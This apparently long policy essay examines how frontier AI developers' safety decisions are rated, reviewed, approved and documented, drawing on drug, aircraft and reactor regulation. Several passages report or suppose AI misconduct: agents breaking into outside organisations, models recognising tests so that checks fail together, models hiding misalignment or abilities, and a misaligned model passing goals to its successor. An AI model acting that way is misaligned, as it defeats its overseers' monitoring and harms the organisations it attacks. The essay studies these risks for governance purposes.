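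A company with careful habits and a vague policy may score lower than one with a detailed policy that its staff ignore. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a system card. A company can also earn marks for setting capability thresholds or hiring auditors, even if the thresholds are too high or the auditors lack the expertise to find anything. Culture counts towards the governance score, but the raters could judge only what each company had written about it.

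The ranking also depends on the raters' choices. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its governance score, which counts for a quarter of the marks. Without it, OpenAI would lead by 33 to 29. Meta finished just above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which rates more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, which came third.

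Events in 2026 provide a rough test of the scores. Agents from the two highest-scoring companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, broke into outside organisations. These companies may have run more hacking tests with more capable agents, so the break-ins do not prove that their frameworks were worse than the others. But nobody could have predicted from the scores that OpenAI's security leaders would not hear about the message board, or that Anthropic would hold back Mythos Preview.

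Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for a policy from May 2025 that it replaced in February 2026. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, complained that in the new version Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the exchange that followed, in which Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A rater can record that the commitment has gone, but someone has to look at Anthropic's decisions to learn how it uses the flexibility.

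### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Anthropic's case rests on three main claims. Its models are probably not very good at acting covertly. They are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. If they did have such misalignment, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. Each claim could help keep the risk low even if another turned out to be wrong. For example, a badly misaligned model might be too unskilled to hide what it was doing.

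METR's best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This makes the conclusion less reassuring, because Anthropic is working to remove those limits and they may be gone by the next model. Low risk due to good monitoring would be more reassuring, since the monitoring might still work on that model.

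Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version and that a rater working from published documents could not have seen.

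Anthropic combines several kinds of evidence about misalignment, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It considers most of them enough to make severe hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely" overall. Combining evidence like this works only if the checks do not share a weakness, which is partly why misalignment is so hard to rule out. Suppose two checks each miss one misaligned model in five. If they fail independently, both will miss only one in 25. But if the models that pass one check do so by recognising it as a test, and they recognise the other too, the two together still miss one in five. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

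The METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument was coherent but could not examine the underlying evidence. METR had more access a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview staff.

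Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to appear, but the public might never have heard of a review that it vetoed.

### More access, and more redaction

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

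METR published a much deeper study on 5 November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for a doubling in the speed of AI progress.

Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

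Anthropic's wording was accurate for that indicator, since 1.97 is below 2. But the indicator is far too uncertain for the 0.03 difference to be meaningful, and Anthropic chose the wording that put it on the safer side of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

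Readers cannot settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Researchers at both organisations had the full evidence and were still unsure how to interpret much of it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Outsiders cannot repeat an assessment whose main evidence is secret, so the public has to trust METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's.

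Outside criticism can at least improve what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public text. Such a revision improves the argument for a decision the company has already made.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI has also allowed outside reviews. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how two researchers found new weaknesses in the company's monitoring during three weeks with access to its code and staff. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach under stricter terms.

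OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, longer than the week Forlini reported. Nearly all the transcripts Wijk and colleagues read dated from 7 July or later. The scope left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI had investigated, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could therefore study why agents had attacked Hugging Face, but not why the company had kept running the tests after staff saw the first signs in May.

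The reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. After they raised questions about how the company had put the data together, it invited them back on 5 and 6 August. They then pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts during a third visit on 15 and 16 August, ten days before publication. Until that visit, they thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was the name of one of the agents. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

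The investigators had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the public report. Wijk and colleagues state that the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for their experiments.

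They also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in after future incidents. They admit that this influenced some of their choices in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their findings.

### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges was responding to Amodei's comparison of evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. A bank supervisor works for the government and the bank cannot send the supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Several of the essay's points also apply to OpenAI.

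METR's size is another problem, since it has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges also objects to METR's free use of models and to its funding. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, which got the money from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but cannot prove it.

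Free access to models seems the least worrying of these points, since researchers who use it to test a company's models do not profit from it. The threat of losing access is more serious. Wijk and colleagues were already considering whether companies would invite investigators again, and a team inside Anthropic has more to lose. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators not to depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its computers, and with permission that Anthropic can withdraw arguably depends on it operationally.

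METR's conduct since then counts against the harshest version of the charge. Five days after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published its finding that the misalignment report was "far from adequate". METR still agreed with the company that the risk was low, which a sceptic could hold against it. It may have agreed because the risk was low, but outsiders have no independent measurement to check this.

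### Regular investigations of root causes

Wijk and colleagues hope their work will set a precedent for independent investigations of misalignment incidents, and think companies should bring outsiders in early. In a June progress report, METR (2026) also argued for periodically assessing a whole company instead of reviewing one model at release. Reviews tied to release would miss internal models such as Anthropic's Model 2. METR tested the periodic approach in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from misaligned agents that these companies used internally.

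Together, these ideas amount to a proposal for regular, independent root-cause investigations, which trace an incident back to the decisions about training, monitoring and staffing that made it possible. For the Hugging Face breach, investigators would have to go back at least to late May. They would ask which employees saw agents reach the internet and whom they told, what behaviour the training had been rewarding, and why executives did not act when two employees warned them about monitoring.

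A fixed schedule would make it harder for a company to invite outsiders only after incidents it handled well. Investigators could also examine a sample of alerts that led to nothing, which would reduce hindsight bias.

### Would reviews make a company's culture less important?

Outside investigators could partly substitute for a good safety culture, so companies with the worst habits would benefit most from them. At OpenAI, an outsider who could read everyone's records might have told the security leaders about the message board. Staff may also think harder about a decision if they expect an investigator to ask about it later.

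Outsiders cannot check every decision because there are too many. Suppose a company makes 25,000 decisions a year that affect safety, and six reviewers each examine five a week for 50 weeks. Together they would see 1,500 decisions, or 6 per cent. If 2 per cent of the company's decisions are bad, a random sample of 1,500 would contain about 30 bad ones, enough to show that the company is careless. But any particular bad decision would have a 94 per cent chance of escaping review. The reviewers could improve their odds by concentrating on the riskiest decisions, though they would often need staff to tell them which those were. Such reviews are therefore more useful for assessing a company's habits than for catching a single disastrous mistake.

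Critics of voluntary reviews point out that the company still controls access, scope and how openly its staff talk. Lawmakers could take away much of its control over access and scope. They could require developers to admit reviewers, let the reviewers choose which dates and records to examine, and pay for the work through an industry levy. They could also forbid companies from vetoing the results. A law could remove every kind of restriction that OpenAI placed on the six-day investigation, although some secrecy would have to remain to protect security.

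Openness is much harder to require. Investigators can demand a log, but they will learn about a vague worry that an engineer never wrote down only if the engineer tells them. The law can protect employees from being fired for talking to reviewers, but it cannot make them mention a doubt that they are not sure is worth anyone's time. They are more likely to mention it in a company where colleagues routinely raise such doubts.

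## Could outside approval replace the developer's judgment?

Outside reviewers can criticise a developer's decision, but they usually report after the developer has made it. Under pre-approval, a company needs permission from an outside body before releasing or using a product. Governments have required this for new drugs, passenger aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades, so there is a long record of what approvers catch and miss.

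### What an approver needs

Outside approval has to cover a defined product, or a company could get approval for one thing and sell another. At some point the company has to stop and wait for the regulator's answer. Both sides have to accept the same test as evidence, and the regulator needs staff who can interpret the results.

Drug approval meets all these conditions fairly well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a particular compound at stated doses for a stated use. Before a company first tries a new drug on people, it must send the FDA its plans and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. Before selling the drug, the company must show that it is safe and effective, normally through randomized trials. FDA doctors and statisticians receive data on individual patients and can redo the company's analysis.

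The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design, and the manufacturer needs further approval for significant changes. Some tests are physical, such as loading a wing to one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Manufacturers use calculations for failures too rare to test. A failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

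The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor at a particular site. Under its older procedure, a company needs one permit to build the reactor and a separate licence to run it. Nobody can test a full meltdown, so the safety evidence consists largely of calculations, supported by experiments on fuel and cooling systems. Frontier AI developers can't test rare catastrophes either, and unlike nuclear engineers, who can rely on well-understood physics, they have no comparable theory for calculating how often a model will misbehave.

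| Condition | Drugs | Aircraft | Reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined product | Compound, dose and use | Design | Design and site | The weights are exact, but abilities change with tools, instructions and further training |
| Moment of decision | First human trial; sale | Before the aircraft enters service | Construction; operation | Release is clear; internal use often begins gradually |
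| Accepted test | Randomised trials | Physical tests and failure calculations | Accident calculations | None for most dangers |
| Regulator able to read the evidence | Yes, with patient-level data | Yes, but it delegates much of the work | Yes | A few small government institutes |

### The record in numbers

Sacks and colleagues (JAMA, 2014) examined 302 applications to the FDA for new drugs between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them when first submitted and 74 per cent eventually. Companies that succeeded only after resubmitting waited a median of 435 extra days. Many refusals concerned the choice of dose or weak evidence that the drug worked, so the figures do not show how many dangerous drugs the FDA stopped. They also leave out drugs that companies abandoned because they expected a refusal.

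Approved drugs often turn out to have safety problems. Downing and colleagues (2017), also in JAMA, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of nearly 12 years, 32 per cent of them needed a new safety warning or, in three cases, were withdrawn for safety reasons. Trials are too small to find every rare side effect, just as a short test of an AI model can miss rare misbehaviour.

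Approvers also have to interpret unclear results, even when they have expertise, data and an accepted kind of test, as the FDA did with the painkiller Vioxx. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 people found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA added a warning about heart risks to the label in 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after another trial. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated in *The Lancet* that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

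Applicants design and pay for most of the drug trials that the FDA reviews. The FDA can inspect trial sites, but the health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the agency had inspected only about 1 per cent of them over the previous several years. An AI regulator could depend less on the applicant, because with access to a model it could run its own tests within weeks, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years and thousands of patients.

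Delays in approving drugs also cause deaths. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while patients lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that later proved unsafe. On these figures, patients gained from faster review, which the government achieved by hiring staff instead of dropping the approval requirement.

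Nuclear safety reviews can take years. NuScale, which designs small reactors, submitted an application of about 12,000 pages to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission at the end of 2016, and the commission finished its safety review in August 2020. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million on the process. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a review ended.

Air travel has the most impressive safety record. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 13.7 million boardings in 2018 to 2022, compared with one per 350,000 in 1968 to 1977. Certification cannot explain all of the improvement, because regulators certified aircraft in both periods while pilot training, technology and accident investigation improved. The later period also includes two crashes of an aircraft whose certification was badly flawed.

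### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail.

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, by 0.6 degrees and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016, Boeing extended the system to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. In this version, a false reading from a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the airflow could activate MCAS, and the software could activate again after the pilots corrected it.

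Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. A House of Representatives committee reported evidence against this in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but nobody told the agency.

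The FAA let about 1,500 Boeing employees carry out certification work on its behalf, with fewer than 50 of its own staff overseeing them. Boeing paid these representatives and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. Delegation had advantages, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and the agency would have needed many more engineers to do the work itself.

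Boeing also had a financial reason to keep pilot training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA group responsible for training agreed without knowing that Boeing had made the system more powerful. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. (A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.)

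The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight set off MCAS repeatedly. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In December, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the problem. It still let the MAX keep flying, with new instructions for pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and many others had done so.

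The FAA then did much more of the approval work itself. It took 20 months to approve the aircraft again, and required MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once for each event. It also required pilots to train in a simulator. A regulator that examined the system closely could therefore make it much safer, although by then the FAA already knew which system to examine.

People at Boeing had known for years about the slow response in the simulator. The FAA might have learned of it if Boeing's safety culture had been better, or if the agency had run the simulator tests itself. Boeing's culture therefore affected the quality of the outside approval. But the FAA, which had no sales at stake, made its own decision to let the MAX keep flying after the first crash.

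### Proposals to license frontier AI

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Schuett and Trager summarise a white paper they wrote with many others. The paper suggests that a regulator might license the deployment of frontier models, and potentially their development. Developers would assess each model's dangers and how well they could control it, and outside experts would scrutinise the results. The findings would determine whether the developer could release the model freely, with safeguards or not at all. If new information appeared after release, the developer would repeat the assessment.

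Anderljung and colleagues argue that governments should step in because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably make a released model safe, and dangerous models can spread through theft or open publication. Unexpected abilities are a reason to test thoroughly before release, but they also make any single approval less reliable. The summary leaves open whether licensing was feasible at the time and how to stop the industry from capturing its regulator. It also acknowledges that some of the white paper's co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and invites readers to be suspicious of bias.

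Licensing faced practical doubts from the start. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, and Timothy Fist ran workshops on it in the summer of 2023. They concluded that it was too early to require training licences or a fixed set of tests, because experts had not agreed on the tests and agencies lacked expertise. They thought a register of large models was a better start, and that requirements to protect weights from theft were closest to ready.

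Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview revived the argument in 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, praised the decision but pointed out that the next developer might not do the same. ARI wants independent testing before deployment and safety cases like those in aviation and energy. It cites GPT-5.3-Codex, which reached OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released it without some safeguards that critics thought this level required. An outside approver could at least have settled, before the release, what OpenAI's policy meant.

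ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would give a government agency the final authority to set and enforce standards. The government would check at first whether developers comply, because no independent market for such checks exists, but private organisations might eventually do this. ARI also wants a defined procedure for restricting or stopping deployment, so that a refusal to allow deployment does not depend on politics.

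AIREA, the bill before Congress, would be weaker than a licence because it sets no pass mark. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a developer that failed to cooperate with government testing would pay at least $1 million a day, and one that took part would receive a report on the risks. A developer that cooperated could still release a model that did badly on every test. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing procedures, so the bill leaves the design of licensing until the government has experience with testing.

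### What governments test in December 2026

No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, or to let the government test it. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation, and the European Union can evaluate models but does not approve them in advance.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies would set a classified benchmark for hacking ability. Developers whose models exceed it could give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the models to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that, under the order's own terms, it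 cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days of access and that some in the industry wanted 14.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). They still had not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Some secrecy makes sense, because developers could train their models for a published hacking test. But outsiders can't tell whether the test measures the right thing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides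 which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, check the assessments.

The government had already gone well beyond voluntary review. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline, days after announcing them. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*, the company said that American officials and the UK institute had tested Fable 5 before launch, and that no tester had found a general way around its safeguards. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent legal process.

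AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let a small group of defenders use Mythos 5, the more powerful of the two models, while Fable 5 stayed offline. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, said that almost nobody in the field saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" without any law or process.

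The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. ARI calls the June actions a de facto licensing scheme. The scheme included a point at which the government decided and had the power to refuse, but there was no accepted test, so developers could not know in advance what would satisfy the approver.

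The American testing centre, now called CAISSI, is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is slightly more than the FDA charges for two major new-drug applications. In November, the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally.

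### What approval could take over

Outside approval is best suited to deciding how to interpret test results before a release. A regulator could run its own tests and refuse permission until the developer resolved any serious doubt. Under this system, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold, the regulator would have decided what to do in the meantime. Its staff would have faced the same uncertain evidence, but without a launch date to meet. The developer would still choose most of the tests done during training and decide how hard to look for hidden abilities.

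Internal deployment could work like the early stages of a drug trial. A developer might expand use gradually and need new permission before adding users or giving the model more access. The order against Anthropic's models, which covered some of its own staff, shows that a government can restrict a company's internal use of its models. But engineers modify internal models far more often than drug companies change a compound. The regulator would have to approve a range of changes in advance, and the developer's staff would judge whether a particular change fell within it.

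The closest parallel for research is a permit to build a reactor. A training licence could require a developer to secure its computers before creating weights that someone might steal. METR recommends that companies forecast a model's abilities and avoid building one that their safeguards could not handle. A regulator could require such a forecast for a large training run, but forecasts would sometimes be wrong. Many small experiments would fall below any sensible size limit, and developers might split a large run to stay under it. Toner and Fist compare this tactic to bank customers splitting payments to avoid the reporting requirement for transactions above $10,000.

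Early warning signs are the hardest to bring under approval, because a company applies for permission when it wants to do something, and ignoring a strange log entry would not prompt an application. A regulator could still control what happens after a shutdown. If OpenAI had needed outside permission to restart its tests in July 2026, an independent reviewer could have asked how so many agents had learned of the same weakness. But OpenAI's security leaders did not know about the message board, so the application would probably not have mentioned it.

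Inspectors on site could look for such facts themselves. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power site. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold the pressure. The damage had developed over years while inspectors worked at the plant. The NRC had wanted the reactor shut by the end of 2001 to check for cracks, but let it run until February after the company provided information that proved false. Inspectors on site can see more than a distant office, but they still depend on what staff tell them and on knowing where to look.

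### Would delaying release make things worse?

A check at release can come after months of internal use. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February 2026, and the public had no comparable model until Fable 5 was announced in June. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from that month, argues that such delays could increase the danger.

The argument is that if a model doing AI research inside a company has harmful goals, it might pass them to its successor before the company submits that successor for approval. By then the successor might be able to hide its goals, or be too useful for anyone to hold back. The regulator would be reviewing a model whose development had already gone wrong. Meanwhile, the public, outside researchers and most officials would know less about what the best models could do, and the few people with access would gain power.

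Suppose a developer starts using a model internally on 1 January, plans to release it on 1 March and has a successor ready for staff on 1 May. Without a review, the public gets the model two months before staff get the successor. If a 90-day review begins on 1 March, the release moves to 30 May, and the public gets a model one generation behind the one staff have had for about a month.

This effect depends on whether the company also needs approval for internal use. If it does, approval delays access for both the public and the company's staff, so the gap between them need not grow. The post recommends delaying release only if development and internal use slow down as well. It also suggests that companies release models close to automating AI research before using them for that research. This would let many outsiders test a model early, but would also give more people access to dangerous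 abilities.

The post concedes that delaying a model's release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that release speeds up competitors, who can use the model for research or train their own models on its answers. It concludes, though with considerable uncertainty, that the benefits of release outweigh these drawbacks. The case for delay is strongest if the main danger comes from outside users, such as people who want to make a weapon. If the main danger is a misaligned model used for research, approval has to come before internal use.

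### Moving judgment to somebody else

An outside approver must still interpret the same incomplete evidence, as the FDA did with Vioxx, and may have worse information than the developer. Supporters can reply that approval is meant to give the decision to someone who does not profit from a launch and who can refuse until the applicant makes a convincing case. This reply answers much of the objection when a developer understands a danger but has reason to play it down. It is less persuasive when nobody at the company has noticed the danger.

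Outside approvers have interests too. A regulator who approves a dangerous model may face public anger, whereas few people notice the benefits lost by delaying a safe one. This encourages caution, perhaps too much. Political pressure or the hope of a job in the industry can push officials toward approval instead. An agency with secure funding, published criteria and a right of appeal would be less exposed to these pressures than the American system of 2026.

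Even a good approver would not make all developers equally safe. Suppose a careful company mistakenly tries to release 10 of every 100 dangerous models, and a careless one tries to release 40. An approver with full information stops 80 per cent of these, leaving 2 from the careful company and 8 from the careless one. If half of the dangerous models have a flaw that does not appear in the application, and the approver misses all of those but still stops 80 per cent of the rest, the numbers rise to 6 and 24. Approval still prevents harm at both companies, but the careless one releases four times as many dangerous models. If the careless company's staff are also less willing to report problems, the difference will be larger.

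## Duties to document and justify: do they change decisions?

Lawmakers can let a developer decide without asking permission but require it to record and defend its reasons. The developer can then move quickly, and the regulator needs fewer experts than it would to approve every model. Most current law on frontier AI takes this approach, which falls between fixed rules and full discretion.

### How writing could help, and how it could go wrong

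Suppose a research manager wants 500 engineers to start using a new model on Monday. Without a duty to explain the decision, the manager can make it in a short conversation. Having to write down why the model is safe enough may lead the manager to notice that nobody has tested it with permission to change shared code. If the document must name the person who decided, that person has more reason to check. Investigators can later use the document to compare what the company knew with what it did. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach contains little about why on-call staff let a test continue on 27 June. A dated note of their reasons would have helped investigators and might have alerted the responders on 5 July to the message board.

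The effect of a duty to justify decisions depends partly on when people learn of it. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed psychological experiments in which people had to justify their judgments. People thought more self-critically when they learned they would have to do this before they formed an opinion, and when their audience was well informed, had unknown views and cared about how they had reached the decision. People who learned of it only after committing themselves tended to look for arguments that supported their position. If staff write a safety report after a launch date is fixed, it may therefore contain good arguments that had no influence on the decision to launch.

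Companies can also copy last quarter's text and change the model's name. Lawyers may discourage staff from writing anything frank, because a plaintiff could use it. In 2014, Anton Valukas investigated for General Motors why the company had taken so long to recall cars with faulty ignition switches. Some employees told him they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. A 2008 company presentation listed 69 words and phrases to avoid, including "defect", "dangerous" and "safety".

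### What developers must write

| Document | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public. Yearly review; changes and reasons within 30 days | The same, but "in detail" | Yearly assessment, or sooner after material changes |
| Report on a new model | Public, at or before release: summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | The same | Model Report to the AI Office when the model goes on the market, with a detailed justification for accepting the risk |
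| Internal use | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule | No separate quarterly report; the Model Report covers use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models |
| Serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

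The European code requires developers to update a Model Report when events undermine it. METR's template also includes a full reassessment of the developer's most capable model on the market every six months. The developer can skip this reassessment if nothing relevant about the model has changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

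Few people will read the reports on internal use. Both states exempt them from public records requests, so outside researchers cannot challenge weak arguments in them. Kwon and Casper point out that officials receive summaries without the underlying test data, and that neither law provides for independent verification. A developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, so a company that assessed very little would have little to summarise, although it might then be breaking its own framework.

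The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law. A company that blacks out part of a published document must explain why and keep the full text for five years, so investigators can check it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has nearly identical rules.

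A large developer that makes a false statement can face a state fine of up to $3 million. A developer that gives the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request risks a much larger fine under the AI Act, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

A law that punishes only false statements gives lawyers a reason to write vague ones. They could replace "We monitor every agent that can change our code", which is false if one team has switched its monitor off, with "We take a robust and proportionate approach to monitoring", which can hardly be false. But both states also penalise a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, so an attorney general could argue that a vague framework does not comply.

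*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government the means to check them. It says the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. Legislators removed some of the checks before passing the bill. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

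### A guide to reporting on internal use

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes one form of report that would satisfy all three regimes. The proposal, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, deliberately goes beyond what the laws require.

A report under the guide covers two dangers: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals it. For each, the developer discusses means, motive and opportunity. For the model, these are whether it could do serious harm unnoticed, whether it is inclined to, and whether the company's access controls and monitoring would give it the chance. Delaney and colleagues expect that arguments from a lack of means will be the first to fail, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when testers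 regularly try to defeat the controls. In the long run they expect motive to matter most, since a sufficiently capable and widely used model may have both means and opportunity.

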